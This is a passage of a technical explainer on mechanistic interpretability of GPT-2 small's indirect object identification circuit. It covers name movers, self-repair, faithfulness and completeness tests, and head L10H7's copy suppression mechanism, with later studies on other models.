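The position signal comes from heads that act at the second mention of S. Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first mention. Induction heads, including L5H5 and L6H9, attend to the token after the first mention, as they would in any repeated sequence. In this task, the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first mention rather than to predict the next word. Patching both groups with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.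 DLA at the final word does not measure this contribution, because these heads write the position signal at an earlier position.

*Interpretability in the Wild* also uses this account to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating IO as well should confuse it. The paper tests this by inserting a sentence about IO, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The model then preferred S in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned S instead.

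### Knocking out the name movers

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. *MURANO* reports a slight rise, from 3.484 to 3.520. We would expect a large drop if the name movers produce the answer.

The TransformerLens notebook compares DLA before and after removing a single head, L9H9. The head contributed 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference, so removing it should have left 0.57. When the notebook set the head's output to zero at the final word, the measured difference was 2.92. L10H7's contribution had become less negative by about 1 logit, and L10H10's had become more positive by about 0.8. Layer norm can't account for the gap, since its scale changed by only about 4%.

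Wang and colleagues repeated path patching after the knockout and selected eight heads that had effects above 2% and were outside the other groups. They called these backup name movers. Four of them, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, attend and write much like the name movers. Two copy IO and S about equally, and two attend mainly to S. After the knockout, L10H7 switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

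L9H9 supplies most of the answer in the intact model, but other heads make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. Activation patching does not fully determine which heads matter. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compared two definitions of a head's effect and found that L9H9 ranked first under one and twelfth under the other. Most of the heads that detect the repeated name ranked low under the definition that put L9H9 first.

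Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts and measured the direct effects of the later layers before and after each removal.

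Other attention layers still compensated. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later attention layers and reduced suppression by MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair does not require dropout, and conclude that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis. But dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small. Because they removed whole layers, their experiment does not show which heads compensated. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components and so favors networks that can work without them.

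### Testing the whole circuit

The complete circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested its faithfulness by mean-ablating every head outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference remained. The circuit kept 87%, or 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56. The test left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit explains how heads move information but not what the MLPs do with it. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

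Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A smaller version without the negative and backup name movers fell short of the full model by only 0.1 logits, even though it omits heads with large effects. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore adds a completeness test, in which removing any set of heads from the circuit should have the same result as removing that set from the whole model. The 26-head circuit did well on random sets and whole classes of heads, but failed on sets chosen one head at a time to be as damaging as possible. For the worst set, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference between the two names.

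A follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, used causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with ones from other prompts wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. Only about 50% of the logit difference remained, and the results varied widely between prompts. Several kinds of test support the name movers' role well, but the full circuit only partly explains how GPT-2 small does the task.

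### Later uses of the circuit and the methods

The task has become a standard test for automated interpretability, so an agent may now recite the published circuit from memory instead of finding it by experiment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with published ones. When they asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the main groups of heads. GPT-5, which they used to judge the agent's answers, also recited the circuit but made mistakes, such as describing L10H7 as a head that attends to the subject's name and lowers its logit.

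L10H7 has a strongly negative DLA score on the logit difference, so it is wrong to describe it as lowering "John". A head that lowered "John" would have a positive score, because it would widen the gap in favour of "Mary". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes a different mistake about this head. It recovered the name movers by activation patching and measured a strong negative effect for L10H7, but labelled it a backup head.

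Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the results to some extent. But a language model that rediscovers this circuit provides little independent confirmation of it.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used activation patching, path patching and DLA to study how six newer models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compare numbers. They gave the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". Activation patching at the last position identified L24H5 and L24H7, which restored about 37% and 20% of the effect. Path patching then showed that L20H12 was the main head feeding both.

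They used DLA for the last step, projecting each MLP neuron's output onto the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No". A neuron in layer 30 favoured "Yes" most, with a score of 2.34, and one in layer 31 favoured "No" most, with a score of −2.23. Path patching from the heads to these neurons linked L24H5 mainly to the first and L24H7 mainly to the second. In this circuit, neurons turn part of the heads' output into an answer, so applying DLA only to the heads would miss that part.

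Other Qwen models showed a similar structure. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, no small group of heads stood out in activation patching, so the analysis did not continue to path patching or DLA.

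## Head L10H7 and copy suppression

L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name in the indirect object task, which is strange behaviour in a model whose training rewards right answers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for the reason in ordinary text. They found that the head mostly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat, and they named this copy suppression. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", it takes three steps:

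1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", a word already in the prompt.
2. At the word "and", L10H7's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

L10H7 makes "war" a likelier continuation of "All's fair in love and" than "love". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without this head, the model predicts "love and love".

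The same steps explain the negative name movers. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. The head responds to a word the model is about to copy, whether or not copying it would be right.

Copy suppression may also explain what Olsson and colleagues called "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, which attend to the token an induction head would predict but lower its logit. On a repeated random sequence, induction heads predict the next token, and a copy-suppressing head then attends to that token's earlier occurrence. It would get a high prefix matching score without comparing any prefixes. McDougall and colleagues call such heads anti-induction heads. They scored heads in several GPT-2 and Pythia models for copy suppression and anti-induction, and the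 two scores correlated strongly among heads where both were positive. L10H7 had the highest score of any GPT-2 small head on both measures.

### Direct and indirect effects on the loss

McDougall and colleagues tested whether DLA would miss much of what L10H7 does by mean-ablating the head's output along separate paths on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path to the logits.

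Up to half of the remaining effect, which was indirect, went through L11H10, the other negative name mover. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter removes L10H7's output from L11H10's input but leaves it in the final residual stream, both heads suppress the same word and the model overcorrects.

*Copy Suppression* then examines the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the loss. In 80% of the sampled cases, all three steps of copy suppression were visible. The logit lens, applied just before the head, placed a word from the context among the ten most likely next tokens. That word was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most, and it was also among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head suppresses a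 third "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

### What the head writes and where it attends

These examples come from the head's most influential moments. To test the mechanism across the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues analysed the weights. They represented each word by the output of the first MLP layer, which identifies a token in GPT-2 small better than the raw embedding does. For the OV circuit, they computed

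W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Ignoring layer norm, each column of this matrix lists what L10H7 would add to every logit if it attended only to one token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, this entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance.

The researchers repeated the test on real text with DLA. They took every pair of positions where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier position, and calculated what the information from that position added to each logit. In 78.24% of pairs, the attended word was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This agrees with the result from the weights, even though a real position also carries information about its context, which the weight calculation leaves out.

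Many of the words that L10H7 fails to suppress are function words such as "of" and "the". In 42% of pairs, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed words but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed word was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The copy suppression paper suggests that the head may suppress a family of related words.

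For the QK circuit, they used the unembedding vector of a word as the query, to imitate a model that is predicting that word, and compared it with every possible word as the key:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows, so the head attends most to the word that the model is predicting. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and unembeddings, so the head might simply be matching similar vectors. The match was much weaker when the first MLP layer's output was used for the query as well as the key, which counts against that explanation.

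A clean query and key are still idealized inputs. On the predictions where L10H7 was most useful, keeping only the part of its key input that lay along the word's own representation reduced attention to the word by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21.

### Testing the 76.9% figure

McDougall and colleagues next measured how much of the head's behaviour survives if they delete everything except copy suppression. Their copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) splits L10H7's output into one vector for each earlier word and applies two filters:

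1. Keep only the vectors from the 5% of earlier words that the logit lens rates likeliest to come next. Replace the others with their averages.
2. Reduce each remaining vector to its projection onto the unembedding vector of its own word, and keep it only if it lowers that word's logit.

To score the result, they compared the model's normal distribution over next tokens, π, with the distribution after ablation, π′, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

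D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) log(π(t) / π′(t))

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The share of the effect explained is

1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

where D_CSPA is the average divergence after the filters and D_MA is the average after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. A score of 100% would mean that the filters removed nothing that mattered to the output. The authors obtained 76.9%.

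| Test | Measure | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on attended words only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Filter on what the head writes only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both filters (CSPA) | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both filters (CSPA) | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both filters (CSPA) | Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from predictions | KL divergence | 25% |
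| Same, with related words and fitted constants | KL divergence | 61% |

The two loss figures differ because gains and losses cancel in an ordinary average. L10H7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps, and CSPA reproduces the net effect better than the effects on individual predictions. KL divergence also gives little weight to improbable tokens. When the correct token is very improbable, L10H7 can change the loss by shifting that token's logit while barely affecting the distribution. CSPA discards such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts strongly.

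The 76.9% figure should also be compared with the results for other heads rather than with zero. The same filters preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, so the test does distinguish it, but by a smaller margin than 76.9% alone suggests.

The most serious gap in CSPA is that it keeps L10H7's real attention weights and discards only words that the model is not predicting. A head that attended to the predicted words for some other reason could therefore pass. To address this, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each word from the part of the residual stream that points along that word's unembedding vector, and left the head's output unfiltered. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect. The method often missed capitalized words, so they added the directions of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for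 every token in the vocabulary, which raised the result to 61%. The fitted constants make the second test more lenient than the first.

The evidence is therefore stronger for what L10H7 writes than for what makes it attend. *All's Fair in Love and Love* identifies the head's query input as the main thing it leaves unexplained.

### How copy suppression causes self-repair

Copy suppression should cause one kind of self-repair. If the name movers stop raising the logit for "Mary", L10H7 has no prediction to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the logit difference partly recovers.

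McDougall and colleagues measured this by recording each later head's DLA on the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. If head c contributes x_c before and y_c after, its share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later components. A head that goes from −1.9 to −0.9 adds 1.0 to the total, just like a head that goes from 0 to 1.0. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%.

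To confirm that the name movers control the negative heads, the researchers replaced only the name movers' input to those heads with values from prompts containing three unrelated names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names, with its attention to IO exceeding its attention to the first mention of S by 0.08. For L11H10, the difference was 0.0006.

L10H7's preference for IO depends partly on the name movers writing W_U[IO] into the residual stream. Adding more of that direction to L10H7's query increased its attention to IO. But in the copy suppression study's breakdown of this preference, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to W_U[IO] contributed slightly more than the part along it. The study does not establish what the perpendicular part represents. DLA cannot be used to find out, because it measures only the part along the unembedding vectors.

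Backup name movers compensate for the ablation differently. They copy names, but the name movers' output makes them attend to those names less. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the names more and raise the IO logit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), L10H6's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were ablated. Removing W_U[IO] from the name movers' output barely changed most backup heads' contributions, so those heads respond to some other signal.

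### Layer norm and MLP neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple case in which DLA and ablation disagree. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by removing 0.7x. DLA credits the early component with x. Ablating it also stops the later component from responding, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Both numbers are correct, and the self-repair is the difference between them:

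self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x

Here ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. The later component suppresses a signal in the normal run, as L10H7 does, and does not have to detect any damage.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in several model families, mostly on a million tokens of general text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, including heads with no attention or MLP layer after them.

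Layer norm explains those cases through the same change of scale that makes DLA inexact. Ablation usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so layer norm amplifies the remaining logits. If the scale before ablation is 1.02 times the scale after it, a gap of 10 logits widens by 0.2. Across many layers, this amplification restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda call the figure directional because they limited the share restored on each token to between 0 and 100%, to stop extreme values from dominating the average. The figure could partly reflect a minority of tokens on which layer norm restored more than the head had contributed.

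MLP neurons also provide part of the compensation for an ablated head. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases, the one that compensated most for ablating L30H8 restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Many of the neurons that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The top neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. There is no comparable total for MLPs because many small changes in opposite directions cancel out.

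Even for one head, self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes ablating a helpful head raised the right logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They varied the signal in an upstream component in steps and found that the contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

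E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Multiplying the signal by λ leaves it normal at λ = 1, removes it at 0 and reverses it at −1. The response of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. In a true-or-false task on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 later units. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative slopes. They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the undamaged model.

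The term "opposition" fits L10H7 well but overstates the evidence for backup heads, because a negative slope shows only that a head's contribution grows as the signal weakens. L10H6's direct contribution grew this way although it was positive from the start. Ahmad and colleagues also found that layer norm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below 30%. Their main intervention reverses a signal instead of removing it, so it need not reduce the norm of the residual stream.

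Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used DLA to measure how much each mechanism contributes to self-repair. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Self-repair restored 0.97 logits of the logit difference. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final layer norm. Copy suppression's share is 33%, or 39% excluding layer norm. The match with GPT-2 small is partly luck, since the two studies ablated different sets of heads, but it suggests that the original figure was not specific to one model.

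### Why models develop such heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, which they label speculative.

The first is overconfidence. Once a model is nearly certain of a token, raising that token's logit further reduces the loss only slightly if the token is right but increases it a lot if the token is wrong. A head that lowers confident predictions would therefore reduce the loss. L10H7's direct effect does spread out the model's distribution and reduce its overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. However, *Copy Suppression* also states that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident, when removing a head that reduces overconfidence should have the opposite result. Even if the head's effect is useful in the finished model, that does not show why the head formed.

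Alternatively, early heads may learn to copy too freely. Simple copying is a good strategy at first because most words become more likely once they have appeared, and suppression could develop later to correct its mistakes. L10H7 mostly does not suppress function words, which fits this account because one appearance of "of" is weak evidence about whether it will come next. But function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than average, which would fit the other explanations equally well.

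The last explanation is that negative heads might cancel a side effect of tied embeddings. When a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the current token's embedding directly raises that token's own logit, which favours immediate repetition. This cannot fully explain copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues also found it in Pythia models, which have untied embeddings and were trained without dropout. Copy suppression was weaker in those models, so tied embeddings may still strengthen it. In GPT-2 Medium, which has tied embeddings, the QK test identified two heads, and both were among the three with the most negative DLA in the indirect object task.

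*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests the copying explanation more directly, using checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models gave the repeated name S a higher logit than the right answer, because some heads were already copying S. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses S gave the second mention of S less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, as the model began to recover. In each of the three models, transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint recovered between 35% and 68% of the eventual improvement in the logit difference.

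Copying thus came before suppression, as the explanation predicts. However, these heads lower S and help the model, whereas L10H7 lowers IO. Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying develops first. Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern using heads they selected by the OV and QK tests. In smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. During training, the size of this overshoot and the strength of copy suppression broadly rose and fell together, which is consistent with suppression developing as a correction but doesn't prove it.

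*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case in small models that fits calibration better. The suppressing head seems to make small adjustments to the result. It works in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read that head's output and correct its errors.

Copy suppression matters less for retrieving names in larger models. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the suppressing heads subtract from the logit difference in undamaged Pythia models. The amount fell from about 1.1 logits (25% of the difference) at 410 million parameters to 0.2 logits (5%) at 12 billion. The larger model therefore had less suppression to release after damage. When the researchers removed retrieval heads that contributed 0.5 logits, the release offset about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and only about 10% in the larger one.

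Copy suppression may also help a model recall a fact when the prompt contradicts it. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. found that the heads favouring the true answer work by suppressing copied words, whether or not they are false. Strengthening these heads can therefore suppress correct facts too.
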